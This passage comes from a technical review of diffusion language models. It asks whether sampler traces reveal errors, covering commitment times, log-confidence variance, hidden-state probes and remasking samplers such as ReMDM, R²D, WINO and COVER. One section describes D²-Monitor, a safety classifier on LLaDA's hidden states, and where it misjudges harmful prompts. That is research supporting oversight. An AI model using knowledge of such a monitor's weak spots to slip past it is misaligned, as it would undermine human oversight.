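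On GSM8K there was no significant link ($p=0.77$). The sampler's schedule could explain this. If the scored text fills the whole canvas and the sampler fills the same number of positions at each step, the average commitment time is about one half for every question, so the area cannot vary with the model's behavior. A strict left-to-right order has a similar effect, because it fixes when each position is committed. Among the GSM8K questions with the largest areas, the correlation between Dream's commitment order and reading order was 0.999. Across all benchmarks, restricting the analysis to answers of more than one token shrank the coefficient from −0.222 to −0.089. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one-token answers, for which the area is one minus the commitment time.

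An early, stable answer can also be wrong. The usual answer was wrong on 78 (19%) of the 418 questions with early, stable answers, and on 77 of those 78, all 20 runs agreed. The published totals imply an error rate of about 43% for all the other questions, so early settling is some evidence of correctness, though easier benchmarks probably account for part of the gap. With model and benchmark held constant, each increase of 0.1 in the area raised the odds of a right answer by 19%.

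### The variance of log-confidence

Yao looked instead at the logged probabilities, and at how evenly they are spread over a generation. Let $q_t$ be the probability of the token committed at step $t$. The proposed warning sign is a high variance of its logarithm:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log q_t-\overline{\log q}\right)^2 .$$

The motivation is that one weak step can spoil a text even when the average is high. Suppose a greedy sampler, which always takes the most likely token, chooses between two candidates at each of two positions. If the correct tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, the sampler gets both right. If they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it gets the second wrong, although the product is 0.36 in both cases.

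Yao's uniform-spreading theorem generalizes the example. Let $q_t$ be the probability of the correct token at step $t$ for a correct text of $n$ tokens, and let $f(q)$ be the chance that the sampler picks a correct token of probability $q$. The chance of recovering the whole text is then $A=\prod_t f(q_t)$. If $\log f$ is a strictly concave function of $\log q$, $A$ is greatest for a given product $P=\prod_t q_t$ exactly when every $q_t$ equals $P^{1/n}$.

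The proof is short. Write $y_t=\log q_t$ and $g(y)=\log f(e^y)$. The sum of the $y_t$ is fixed at $\log P$, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average, so

$$\log A=\sum_t g(y_t)\le n\,g\!\left(\frac{\log P}{n}\right),$$

with equality only if all the $y_t$ are equal. Expanding $g$ around the average $\bar y$ shows why variance is the natural measure of the loss:

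$$\log A\approx n\,g(\bar y)-\frac{n}{2}\,|g''(\bar y)|\,\mathrm{Var}(\log q).$$

The concavity has to come from a model of how the sampler goes wrong. Yao gives all the remaining probability, $1-q$, to a single competitor and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both log-probabilities. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$f(q)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log q-\log(1-q)}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right).$$

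In a numerical check, this satisfies the condition for $\sigma$ up to about 1.05. At $\sigma=0.5$, the sampler recovers the 0.6 and 0.6 pair 51% of the time and the 0.9 and 0.4 pair 28% of the time.

A real greedy sampler adds no such noise. Without it, and with one competitor per token, the sampler recovers any text whose correct tokens all have probabilities above 0.5, however uneven those probabilities are. The product $P$ also isn't constant in practice, since the network gives the same text different probabilities when the tokens are unmasked in different orders. More importantly, the theorem compares ways of spreading one known text's probability over the steps. An overseer doesn't know the correct text, has only the logged probabilities of the tokens the sampler chose, and wants to compare answers to different questions. The theorem makes variance reasonable to try, but whether it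 predicts errors has to be tested.

Yao tested it on 94,852 answers from LLaDA-2.1-mini, using four unmasking rules and four benchmarks. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest ending to an everyday scene, CMath contains Chinese primary-school maths problems, MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten options, and IFEval checks whether the model follows explicit instructions. In all 16 combinations, right answers had a lower average variance than wrong ones. The correlations between variance and correctness are:

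| | Left to right | Confidence | Margin | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| CMath | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| IFEval | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

The consistency is impressive, but most of the correlations are weak. Twelve of the sixteen are no stronger than 0.18, and two of the IFEval differences could be due to chance. Converted to ranking scores, where 0.5 is chance, the figures for the confidence rule are about 0.62 on HellaSwag, 0.63 on CMath, 0.69 on MMLU-Pro and 0.55 on IFEval.

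The random column is the most useful for separating order from probability. A random order contains no information about the model, yet variance still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and on CMath it did so better than under any other rule. The formula also ignores the sequence of steps, so shuffling the rows of a finished log would leave the variance unchanged. The variance depends only on the logged probabilities, and order affects it only by determining what text was visible when the network produced them.

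Variance might merely repeat what average confidence already shows. When nearly all tokens have a confidence close to 1, their logarithms are all close to zero, so the average is high and the variance is low. Yao therefore split the answers to each benchmark at the median of both measures:

| Accuracy (%) | HellaSwag | CMath | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High average, low variance | 84.7 | 92.7 | 62.3 | 77.9 |
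| High average, high variance | 83.7 | 89.6 | 60.7 | 72.1 |
| Low average, low variance | 77.3 | 94.1 | 34.4 | 64.7 |
| Low average, high variance | 73.5 | 77.0 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, average confidence matters far more than variance. The evidence for variance is strongest on CMath, where answers with low average confidence and low variance were right more often than those with high average confidence and high variance. The paper states that low variance is never worse at a similar average, but its IFEval figures contain an exception (64.7% for low variance against 67.3% for high). The table also pools all four unmasking rules, including random order, which produces high variance and poor answers. Some of the apparent effect of variance is therefore probably due to random order.

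The same problem affects Yao's attempt to choose between orders. For each question, the selector took the answer from the rule with the lowest variance. It scored 52.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 54.8% for always using left-to-right order, and it did not beat the best single rule on any benchmark. Choosing the highest variance instead scored 20.0%, almost the same as the random rule's 19.6%. Variance therefore separated random order from the three reasonable rules but did not help choose among those three.

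### Pass counts, probabilities and drafts compared

The studies so far each tested one kind of record. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, computed many scores from the same runs, which allows a direct comparison. They used eight datasets of questions, summaries and translations, with three masked models: LLaDA-1.5, Dream and ReFusion, a model that combines diffusion with autoregressive decoding. (A fourth model, DiffusionGemma, has no mask token.)

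Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, tracks how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded, up to half of all answers. Discarding at random scores 0, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Rejection ratio | LLaDA-1.5, average | Dream, average | ReFusion, average | LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | Dream, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
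| Number of forward passes | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| "Remasked" tokens per step | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Changes in the top prediction | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Change of meaning | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Probability at commitment | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Probability and meaning combined | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Repeated sampling (KLE) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

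The token probabilities at commitment provide most of the trace's predictive information. On average, they are better predictors than the number of passes for all three models, and they need no extra computation because the sampler has already calculated them. The score is the average negative log-probability of the committed tokens. This is the geometric mean from the calibration studies on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks answers in the same order and has the same weaknesses.

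The sampler here was Fast-dLLM's, so the "remasked" row presumably counts proposals that the sampler declined to commit. This would explain why the count tracks the number of passes so closely. The row is not evidence about samplers that erase text.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measure how much the meaning of the text changes during generation. At each step, they fill every masked position with its current top prediction, and a separate language model rates how far this draft differs in meaning from the final text. The score is the average of these differences over the run. They prove that, for a perfectly calibrated network and an ideal measure of meaning, the expected difference can't exceed the training loss. This bound connects the score to how hard the text is to predict, but it doesn't guarantee anything about an individual answer.

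The drafts were almost useless on GSM8K, perhaps because a wrong digit barely changes the overall meaning of a worked solution, while harmless rewording changes it more. They did much better on translation into English, particularly for Dream, with ratios of 0.56 from French and 0.62 from German.

D-CoCoA-L, the combined row in the table, multiplies the commitment score by the change of meaning within each block. For LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, it almost matches KLE, which generates several more answers at temperature 1 and measures how much their meanings vary. D-CoCoA-L needed about 3.9 trillion extra operations per GSM8K answer, while KLE needed 1,870 trillion. Repeated sampling was still clearly better for ReFusion, and for Dream on GSM8K. Some other sampling methods also beat KLE, and the best averaged 0.53 for Dream. For LLaDA-1.5, adding two complete generations to D-CoCoA-L raised its average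 from 0.35 to 0.38, level with the best sampling method tested.

None of these scores uses the order in which positions were committed. The studies also did not compare that order with the logged probabilities on the same runs, so we don't know what the order adds to prediction beyond those probabilities.

### Hidden states

An overseer with access to the network can also record its hidden states, which contain more information than the output probabilities. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained simple classifiers on hidden states from seven points in a 128-step run to predict whether LLaDA's and Dream's final outputs would be correct.

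On GSM8K, the ranking score was already 0.67 to 0.71 at the first step, when every output position was still masked, and rose to between 0.78 and 0.82 by the last step. Gains were similar on code and science questions. On JSON, the score started close to 0.80 and hardly improved.

The early signal seems to come from the prompt. A classifier that used an autoregressive model's hidden states from the prompt alone did about as well on most tasks. Chiu and Liu also started each JSON task with five random seeds, scored the runs after one step and completed only the most promising one. This didn't improve accuracy. Their classifier could tell hard prompts from easy ones, but not good runs from bad ones on the same prompt.

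That distinction applies to the other studies too. The variance results compare answers to different questions, and disagreement between repeated runs is by definition a property of the question. A high uncertainty score may mean only that the question is hard, not that this particular run went wrong. That is a good reason for an overseer to check the answer, but it is much less useful for deciding which of several answers to the same question to keep.

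The question alone doesn't explain the later rise in the ranking score, but part of the rise comes from simple features of the answer, such as its length. A classifier can use these features because the network's input includes most of its own answer by the final steps. Matching the answers by length lowered the ranking score by up to 0.09, but the score remained well above chance.

Chiu and Liu's hidden-state classifiers were 5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than rules based on average entropy or average top probability. Those rules averaged over positions that were still masked, rather than using the probabilities at commitment, which performed best among the low-compute scores in the larger comparison. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a hidden-state classifier against the commitment score. The classifier reached average rejection ratios of 0.36 for LLaDA-1.5, 0.41 for Dream and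 0.36 for ReFusion, 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the commitment score, but it needed 500 to 1,000 labelled examples from each dataset.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, built a safety monitor by training a linear classifier to detect harmful user prompts from LLaDA's hidden states, and applied it at every step. They counted the steps at which the classifier's score fell close to the boundary between safe and harmful, and called this hesitation. The classifier's F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, was 10 to 14 points lower on prompts with at least one such step than on the rest. The gap was about 30 points between the prompts with the fewest such steps and those with the most.

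Token entropy and average confidence predicted the classifier's failures less well than hesitation did. Liu and colleagues used each signal in turn to select about half of the prompts for a larger classifier. The larger classifier was about 13 points more accurate than the simple one on the prompts selected by hesitation, and about 7 points more accurate on those selected by entropy or confidence. This difference is expected, because distance from the boundary measures the classifier's own uncertainty, while entropy measures the language model's uncertainty about words. The experiment supports using hesitation to decide when to consult a larger safety classifier, but it doesn't test whether the model's answers are correct.

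### Would the results survive a different sampler?

Pass counts are the most fragile predictor. A quota fixes them in advance, so under a quota they can't predict anything. They also predict little when they barely vary. On MMLU, the canvas had only three positions and LLaDA-1.5 generally finished in one pass, so the number of passes had a rejection ratio of 0.02, compared with 0.47 for the probability at commitment on the same answers.

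Commitment times depend on which positions the sampler may fill. When LLaDA decoded in blocks in the runs by Yeom and colleagues, its typical MATH-500 answer came so late that its area would be only 0.05, however stable it was. A cut-off of 0.9 from a run without blocks would therefore classify nearly every answer as late. Amador Díaz López doesn't name the unmasking rule, the number of steps or the temperature, so it is hard to tell which other samplers the 0.854 result should apply to. The study excluded LLaDA2.1-mini because its sampler can edit committed tokens, and a token that can still change has no final commitment time until the run ends.

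Variance appeared under all four of Yao's rules, but its scale differs so much between them that an overseer couldn't use a single cut-off and would have to compare answers produced by the same rule. On MMLU-Pro, right answers under random order had an average variance of 0.44, while wrong answers under the confidence rule had 0.11. All the graded runs were greedy and filled one token per step. When Yao raised the temperature to 1 for open-ended text, the average variance was 1.5 under the confidence rule and between 26 and 31 under the other three. At that temperature a few improbable draws dominate the measure, and whether it still predicts errors is untested. Filling several tokens at once is also a problem, because each token's probability is computed without accounting for the others filled in the same step.

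The probabilities at commitment should transfer more easily, since any sampler can log them. But Vazhentsev and colleagues measured them only at temperature zero and with one rule, Fast-dLLM's, which requires higher confidence when it fills more positions at once. A confidence threshold also removes most low values from the log, which leaves less variation to rank answers by. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between a threshold and a quota, even if they rank answers equally well under both.

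Only the safety monitor has been directly tested for transfer between rules. Liu and colleagues trained it on runs that used LLaDA's confidence rule, then applied it without retraining to runs that used the entropy and random rules. It outperformed the alternative classifiers under all three. But the monitor judges the prompt, which stays visible and unchanged throughout generation, so a change in unmasking order should affect it less than a score that judges the answer.

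## What does a remasking event reveal in ReMDM?

In nearly all the samplers described so far, a token stays fixed once the sampler has filled it in. ReMDM, short for remasking diffusion model, can turn a visible token back into a mask. This actually erases the token, unlike what LLaDA's developers call remasking. Most versions of ReMDM choose the tokens to erase at random, so a word's disappearance doesn't show an overseer that the model has lost confidence in it.

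Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, designed the ReMDM sampler to repair mistakes, such as those caused by filling several positions at once. In their example, a text can begin "They sell" or "She sells", and a sampler that draws both words in the same step can produce "She sell". LLaDA's original sampler could not change either word afterwards. ReMDM may later mask one of them, and the network then predicts it again based on the other.

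### One step of the sampler

Let time run from 1, when everything is masked, to 0, when the text is finished, and let $\alpha_t$ be the planned share of visible positions at time $t$. An ordinary masked diffusion sampler moves from $t$ to a slightly smaller time $s$ by leaving the visible tokens alone and filling each masked position with probability $(\alpha_s-\alpha_t)/(1-\alpha_t)$. ReMDM masks each visible token with probability $\sigma_t$, and fills each masked position with the higher probability

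$$f_t=\frac{\alpha_s-(1-\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

The increase is exactly enough to replace the erased tokens. After the step, the expected share of visible positions is

$$(1-\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,f_t=\alpha_s ,$$

the same as without remasking. Both samplers start from a fully masked canvas, so by induction the chance that a position is visible at any given time is the same for both. This is what it means for ReMDM to keep the marginals of ordinary masked diffusion. With $\sigma_t=0$ the two samplers are identical.

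Since $f_t$ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, which limits how much the sampler can erase:

$$\sigma_t\le\sigma_t^{\max}=\min\left\{1,\frac{1-\alpha_s}{\alpha_t}\right\}.$$

The noise schedule leaves a share $1-\alpha_s$ of the sequence masked after the step, and the newly remasked tokens have to fit within that share. At the last step this share is zero, so the sampler can't remask anything.

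The unchanged marginals also let ReMDM use a network trained for ordinary masked diffusion. Under either training loss, the network receives the same mix of partly masked texts and predicts the same hidden tokens. The losses differ only in the weight on each prediction, which is proportional to $f_t$, and $f_t$ grows with $\sigma_t$. A perfect network minimises the loss whatever the weights are. To see how much the weights matter for a real network, Wang, Schiff and colleagues trained networks on small molecules with both losses. The validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 2.09 with the ordinary loss and between 2.10 and 2.12 with the remasking loss.

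The proof assumes that every visible token is correct, though. A real network gets some tokens wrong and then has to predict the rest from text that contains those errors, and we can't infer from the equal marginals whether remasking and refilling tokens will recover a good text.

### Five ways to set the remasking probability

Any $\sigma_t$ below the bound is allowed, and Wang, Schiff and colleagues tried several:

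- The cap variant uses a constant such as 0.02, or the upper bound where that is lower.
- The rescale variant multiplies the upper bound by a constant factor.
- The confidence variant divides the remasking probability among the visible tokens, with larger shares for those that the network was less confident in.
- The switch variant decodes normally at first and turns remasking on at a set time.
- The loop variant decodes normally up to a point, then holds the share of visible tokens constant while it erases and refills, and finally fills the remaining masks without further erasure.

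Switch and loop only decide when remasking happens, so a developer combines them with one of the other three. According to the ReMDM project page, they delay remasking because erasing tokens early, when few are visible, may do little good and slow generation. A trace may therefore show no remasking in its first half because the schedule had not yet allowed it.

### What the lottery looks like over 100 steps

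Suppose the canvas has 100 positions, the sampler takes 100 steps, the planned share of visible positions rises linearly ($\alpha_t=1-t$), and the rescale factor is 0.1. Halfway through, $\alpha_t=0.50$ and $\alpha_s=0.51$. The upper bound on the remasking probability is $0.49/0.50=0.98$, so the sampler remasks each visible token with probability $0.1\times0.98=0.098$.

| Time left | Visible tokens | Upper bound | Remasking probability | Average number erased | Average number filled |
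| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The probability of remasking a token doesn't depend on the network's predictions. Halfway through sampling, a token that the network filled with confidence 0.999 and one that it filled with confidence 0.2 both have a 9.8% chance of being remasked. Remasking is therefore not evidence about the model's confidence, just as the order of filling isn't under the random rule, and this also holds for the cap variant.

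Erasures are also common, with about 245 over the whole run, or 2.45 per position. A token that is visible halfway through has a 14% chance of reaching the end without being erased, even if the network is certain of it throughout. The step of commitment is then the step at which the sampler refills the position after its last random erasure.

The refill is more informative because the network has to predict the remasked token again, usually with more text in view than the first time, and the new probability can be logged. As under the random rule, these new probabilities are a fair sample of positions. If a name was filled in with probability 0.4 near the start and the network gives it 0.97 after remasking, the later figure is the better guide to how well the name fits the text.

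Whether the same token returns is a cruder signal, since the sampler draws it at random. In their text experiments, Wang, Schiff and colleagues also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens. Any token with a probability of at least 0.9 was then certain to be drawn, so its return doesn't show whether that probability was 0.9 or 0.9999.

### The confidence variant

The one variant meant to single out doubtful tokens does so only weakly. Let $\psi_i$ be the probability that the network gave to the visible token at position $i$ when the sampler last filled it. The token's remasking probability is

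$$\sigma_t^{(i)}=\sigma_t\,\frac{e^{-\psi_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\psi_j}} ,$$

where the sum runs over the visible positions, because masked ones get a weight of zero. Since $\psi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the weight $e^{-\psi_i}$ lies between 0.37 and 1. No token can be more than $e\approx2.7$ times as likely to disappear as another at the same step. For a token filled at 0.3 and one filled at 0.99, the ratio is $e^{0.69}$, or about 2.

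Suppose a tenth of the visible tokens were unmasked with confidence 0.3 and the rest with confidence 0.99. A remasked token then has an 18% chance of being a low-confidence one, compared with 10% if the sampler chose uniformly at random. On average, more than four in five remasked tokens are therefore ones the network was almost certain of when it filled them in.

The score is also out of date, as it was in Mask-Predict, because it isn't updated after the token is filled. Suppose the network fills in "Paris" with probability 0.99 and the sampler later adds a sentence about the Colosseum. If "Paris" were masked again, the network might now give it a probability of 0.05, but the stored score is still 0.99, so "Paris" is one of the tokens least likely to be erased. The network's current output for that position doesn't help, because this kind of model copies visible tokens with probability 1.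 Some other samplers rescore visible tokens.

The way the code normalises the weights makes a large difference to how many erasures there are. In the formula the weights add up to 1, so the sampler erases $\sigma_t$ tokens per step on average, across the whole canvas. In the example with 100 positions, that would cut the number of erasures from about 245 to about 7. A developer who multiplied the weights by the number of visible tokens would get something like the original 245. The ratio between two tokens is the same in both cases, but an overseer who wants to know whether seven erasures are many or few has to look up the normalisation in the code that produced the trace. (The paper itself isn't consistent here. Its text gives masked positions a score of plus infinity, which removes them from the sum, but its pseudocode starts them at minus infinity, which would give them all the weight.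 That would make sense only if the pseudocode stored negative probabilities.)

Wang, Schiff and colleagues found that adding the confidence weights improved the generation of small molecules, written as strings of up to 32 tokens. With their preferred rescale factor of 0.9, the plain rescale variant erases about 14 of the 16 visible tokens at each step around the halfway point, but with the weights as printed, it erases fewer than one. The improvement could therefore come from erasing far fewer tokens, so it is weak evidence that the sampler found the right ones to erase.

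### Text quality by number of steps

ReMDM became known for its results in unconditional text generation, where the model writes without a prompt. Wang, Schiff and colleagues reused a 169-million-parameter network that some of them had helped train on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and generated 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens with each sampler. They scored the texts with MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and gives 1 for a perfect match. The forward-backward and flow-matching correctors are earlier methods for remasking tokens, and both amount to particular choices of $\sigma_t$ in ReMDM.

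| MAUVE, by number of steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remasking | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Forward-backward corrector | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.197 | 0.243 |
| Flow-matching corrector | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.211 | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.269 |
| ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.610 | 0.656 |

An autoregressive model of the same design scored 0.760. Without remasking, steps beyond 1,024 are useless, since there are only 1,024 tokens to fill. ReMDM can use those steps to remask tokens and predict them again.

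The ReMDM scores in the table come from the cap variant up to 512 steps, and from the loop variant with a cap of 0.02 and 90% of the canvas visible from 1,024 steps on. At those settings the loop erases about 18 tokens per step. If it takes up half of the steps, as the start and end times suggest, the 4,096-step run erased each position about 37 times on average. None of the scores used the confidence variant, so the erasures that produced the best texts carried no information about the model's doubt.

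More remasking can make the text worse. With the cap variant and 1,024 steps, raising the cap from 0.008 to 0.2 lowered MAUVE from 0.36 to 0.02. The texts nevertheless became far more predictable as measured by a separate language model, GPT-2 Large, and in an extreme case the sampler produced little but one repeated word. A network refilling words in such a text would presumably assign them very high probabilities, so high probabilities at refilling don't guarantee a good text.

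These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (2026) used ReMDM's samplers with a newer network, which scored 0.707 in 512 steps with the confidence variant and 0.722 in 1,024 steps with the loop. Without remasking, the same network scored 0.495 in 1,024 steps.

MAUVE also misses some errors. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the network with exact probabilities from an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before, so any remaining error had to come from the sampler. With few steps, ReMDM and the three other samplers they tested produced pairs of neighbouring tokens at clearly wrong rates, yet MAUVE could still be high. A good MAUVE score therefore doesn't prove that remasking has repaired all the "She sell" errors.

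### The version tested on LLaDA

For their test on LLaDA, Wang, Schiff and colleagues changed how the sampler chooses which tokens to remask. The sampler first fills 28 of 32 positions using LLaDA's usual procedure. For the next 32 steps, it remasks the tokens with the lowest stored confidence (one per step on Countdown and four on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions) and fills the same number. It then fills whatever is still masked.

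| | Countdown, solved | TruthfulQA, closeness to right minus wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 45.2% | 27.1 |
| LLaDA with the flow-matching corrector | 44.8% | 28.2 |
| LLaDA with ReMDM | 46.1% | 29.5 |

The gains are statistically significant but small, and the extra loop roughly doubles the number of steps if LLaDA fills one token at a time.

This version selects tokens by score rather than at random, so an erasure shows that the token had one of the lowest stored scores on the canvas. That score may still be high, because the sampler erases a token at every step of the loop, even if the lowest score is 0.98. The scores are also as out of date as in the confidence variant. A log labeled only "ReMDM" could come from this sampler or from one that erases at random, and an erasure means something different in each case.

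### Random remasking on Sudoku and code

One might expect that a sampler would do better by erasing the tokens it has reason to doubt. Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, found the opposite on hard Sudoku puzzles. Their sampler, R²D (random remask-denoise), works as follows:

1. The network predicts the whole text, taking the most likely token at every masked position.
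2. The sampler masks a random selection of positions, and every position has the same chance of being in it.
3. It repeats both steps, with the same number of masks each time, until the predicted text has stayed the same for several passes or a budget runs out.
4. It lowers the number of masks slightly and starts again, until no masks are left.

The argument for choosing at random begins with a perfect network. If a text comes from the true distribution of texts, and the sampler masks a random part of it and refills that part correctly, the result also comes from the true distribution. For an imperfect network, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on a single round. Let $D$ be the distance (KL divergence) between the true distribution and the sampler's current one, and $D'$ the distance after the round. Then

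$$D'\le\rho\,D+\epsilon .$$

The factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old error that survives the masking, and $\epsilon$ is the new error that the network adds when it refills the masks. Masking more of the text makes $\rho$ smaller but usually makes $\epsilon$ larger. Suppose heavy masking has $\rho=0.3$ and $\epsilon=0.4$, and light masking has $\rho=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.02$. From a distance of 2, heavy masking guarantees a new distance of at most 1.0, and light masking at most 1.82. From a distance of 0.5, the bounds are 0.55 and 0.47, so only light masking guarantees an improvement. This is why R²D starts with many masks and ends with few.

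They tested the choice of positions directly by remasking the least confident tokens instead of random ones, keeping the rest of the sampler the same. The budget is the maximum number of extra rounds at each level of masking.

| Sudoku accuracy (%), by budget | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random remasking | 65.8 | 75.6 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 97.5 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 69.6 |

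Erasing the digits with the lowest confidence worked slightly better on the smallest budget, but extra rounds then barely improved the results. In the puzzles that remained unsolved, this was evidently not enough to remove the mistakes. A wrong digit with high confidence can stay in place for the whole run, and the digits around it have to fit it.

The stall may also be partly due to the sampler repeating itself. It always takes the most likely token, so if it also chooses positions by a fixed rule, it will do the same thing every time it returns to the same canvas. Random masks break such cycles. A rule that favoured low-confidence tokens but kept some randomness might therefore do better than the second row, but the experiment doesn't test one.

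With an ordinarily trained network and the same budget, R²D solved 93.5% of the Sudoku puzzles and ReMDM solved 54.7%. But in that comparison ReMDM drew its tokens at random, while R²D took the most likely ones. With a network that Zhou and colleagues had trained to correct its own errors, changing only ReMDM's token choice from random to most likely raised its score from 40.0% to 92.3%, against 97.5% for R²D. The fairer estimate of R²D's advantage is therefore about 5 points.

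Sudoku also suits the method, because a few visible digits often determine a hidden one. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming test, R²D brought LLaDA2.1-mini to 85.4%, compared with 71.6% for ReMDM and 82.9% for the model's own published result. The lead over the published result is about four problems out of 164. The extra rounds make decoding much slower. At the largest budget, R²D took 49 seconds per Sudoku puzzle, compared with 0.6 seconds for ordinary decoding.

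If random remasking remains competitive, developers will have a reason to use samplers whose erasures carry no information about the network's uncertainty. An overseer of R²D can instead look at the values the network fills in after each erasure. Suppose the sampler masks two Sudoku cells 40 times each. The network refills one with 7 every time, and the other with 7 in 25 passes and 4 in 15. The refills, unlike the erasure counts, show that the network's answer for the second cell depends on which other cells are visible. A cell that the network always refills with the same value may still be wrong.

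The number of passes is also informative, because R²D moves on only when its predictions settle. On Sudoku it used an average of 5,742 passes out of a possible 20,817. But the test for settling gets easier to pass as fewer cells are masked. When only one of 81 cells is masked at a time and the network leaves the visible digits unchanged, five unchanged predictions in a row cover at most a handful of masked cells. An unchanged grid is much stronger evidence when half of the cells were masked.

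## Do samplers that remask doubtful tokens reveal doubt?

The samplers WINO, Saber and COVER score visible tokens again as the text fills in, which avoids the out-of-date scores of ReMDM's confidence variant. They work with LLaDA and Dream without retraining. The tokens they erase are to some extent the ones the model is unsure of, but the model immediately predicts the same token again in most cases.

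The natural score for this purpose is leave-one-out confidence, the probability that the network gives to a visible token when that token is hidden and the rest of the text is shown:

$$\ell_i=p_\theta(x^i\mid x^{-i}).$$

In the Colosseum example, this score is the 0.05 that "Paris" would get if it were masked again. Computing it directly takes an extra forward pass for every token, and the network's ordinary output at a visible position is a poor substitute.

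### How WINO checks its tokens

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-In, Narrow-Out*, found a way to approximate all these scores in the same forward pass that fills the masks. At each step, their sampler, WINO, does the following:

1. It appends a "shadow" copy of the current block that consists only of masks. Each shadow mask has the same position number as the token it checks.
2. It lets each shadow mask read the whole text except the token it checks. The ordinary positions can't read the shadow masks, so their predictions stay the same.
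3. It fills every masked position in the block whose confidence exceeds a lenient threshold, between 0.5 and 0.7.
4. It remasks every token that was already visible in the block if the corresponding shadow mask gives that token a probability below a stricter threshold, usually 0.9.

The shadow score is an approximation. In a network with many layers, the internal states of the surrounding words contain some information about the token, so hiding the token doesn't remove all the information about it.

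A sampler that can remask tokens could keep filling and remasking the same positions forever. Frković and colleagues describe a guard against this in WINO's code, which makes the sampler remask fewer positions than it filled at the previous step. If it filled four positions, it can remask at most three, starting with the lowest scores, and if it filled only one, it can't remask any. A token can therefore stay visible despite a very low score, and an overseer needs to see the scores to notice this.

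A GSM8K question about the total age of five siblings shows WINO making a real correction. At step 42, its last line gave a total of 86, while much of the working was still masked. By step 51, it had filled in the working and changed the total to the correct 84. LLaDA's usual sampler committed to a total of 96 before the working was complete, and its finished text made both brothers 24 years old, so that the five ages add up to 96.

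### Saber and COVER

Saber, which Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Saber*, designed mainly for writing code, looks for tokens whose confidence has fallen since the previous step. If it has just filled $|D_t|$ positions, it remasks the

$$\mu_t=\max\left(1,\left\lfloor |D_t|/\mu\right\rfloor\right)$$

tokens with the largest drops, where $\mu$ is a setting. With $\mu=4$, it remasks two tokens after filling nine positions and one after filling three.

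The 1 in the formula means that Saber has to remask something at every step, even if nothing has become doubtful. Suppose the confidence scores of three visible tokens go from 0.99 to 0.97, from 0.95 to 0.95 and from 0.60 to 0.61. Saber remasks the first token, although its score is still the highest of the three. Saber takes these scores from the network's ordinary output at visible positions. When Frković and colleagues made WINO use that output instead of the shadow scores, WINO's remasking no longer improved accuracy.

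COVER, the sampler in Xiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop the Flip-Flop*, checks only a few visible tokens at each step. It masks them in the input, but lets the other positions keep reading the internal states that it stored for them at the previous step, so the rest of the text loses no context. At the checked position itself it leaves the stored state out, which keeps the token from influencing its own check. COVER then compares the network's top prediction with the token on the canvas:

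- If they match, it keeps the token.
- If they differ and the new token's confidence exceeds the filling threshold (0.7 to 0.9), it replaces the token immediately.
- If they differ and the new token's confidence is lower, it remasks the position.

To choose which tokens to check, COVER gives each visible token $j$ the score

$$-\log p(x^j)\;\frac{1+a_j}{1+b_j},$$

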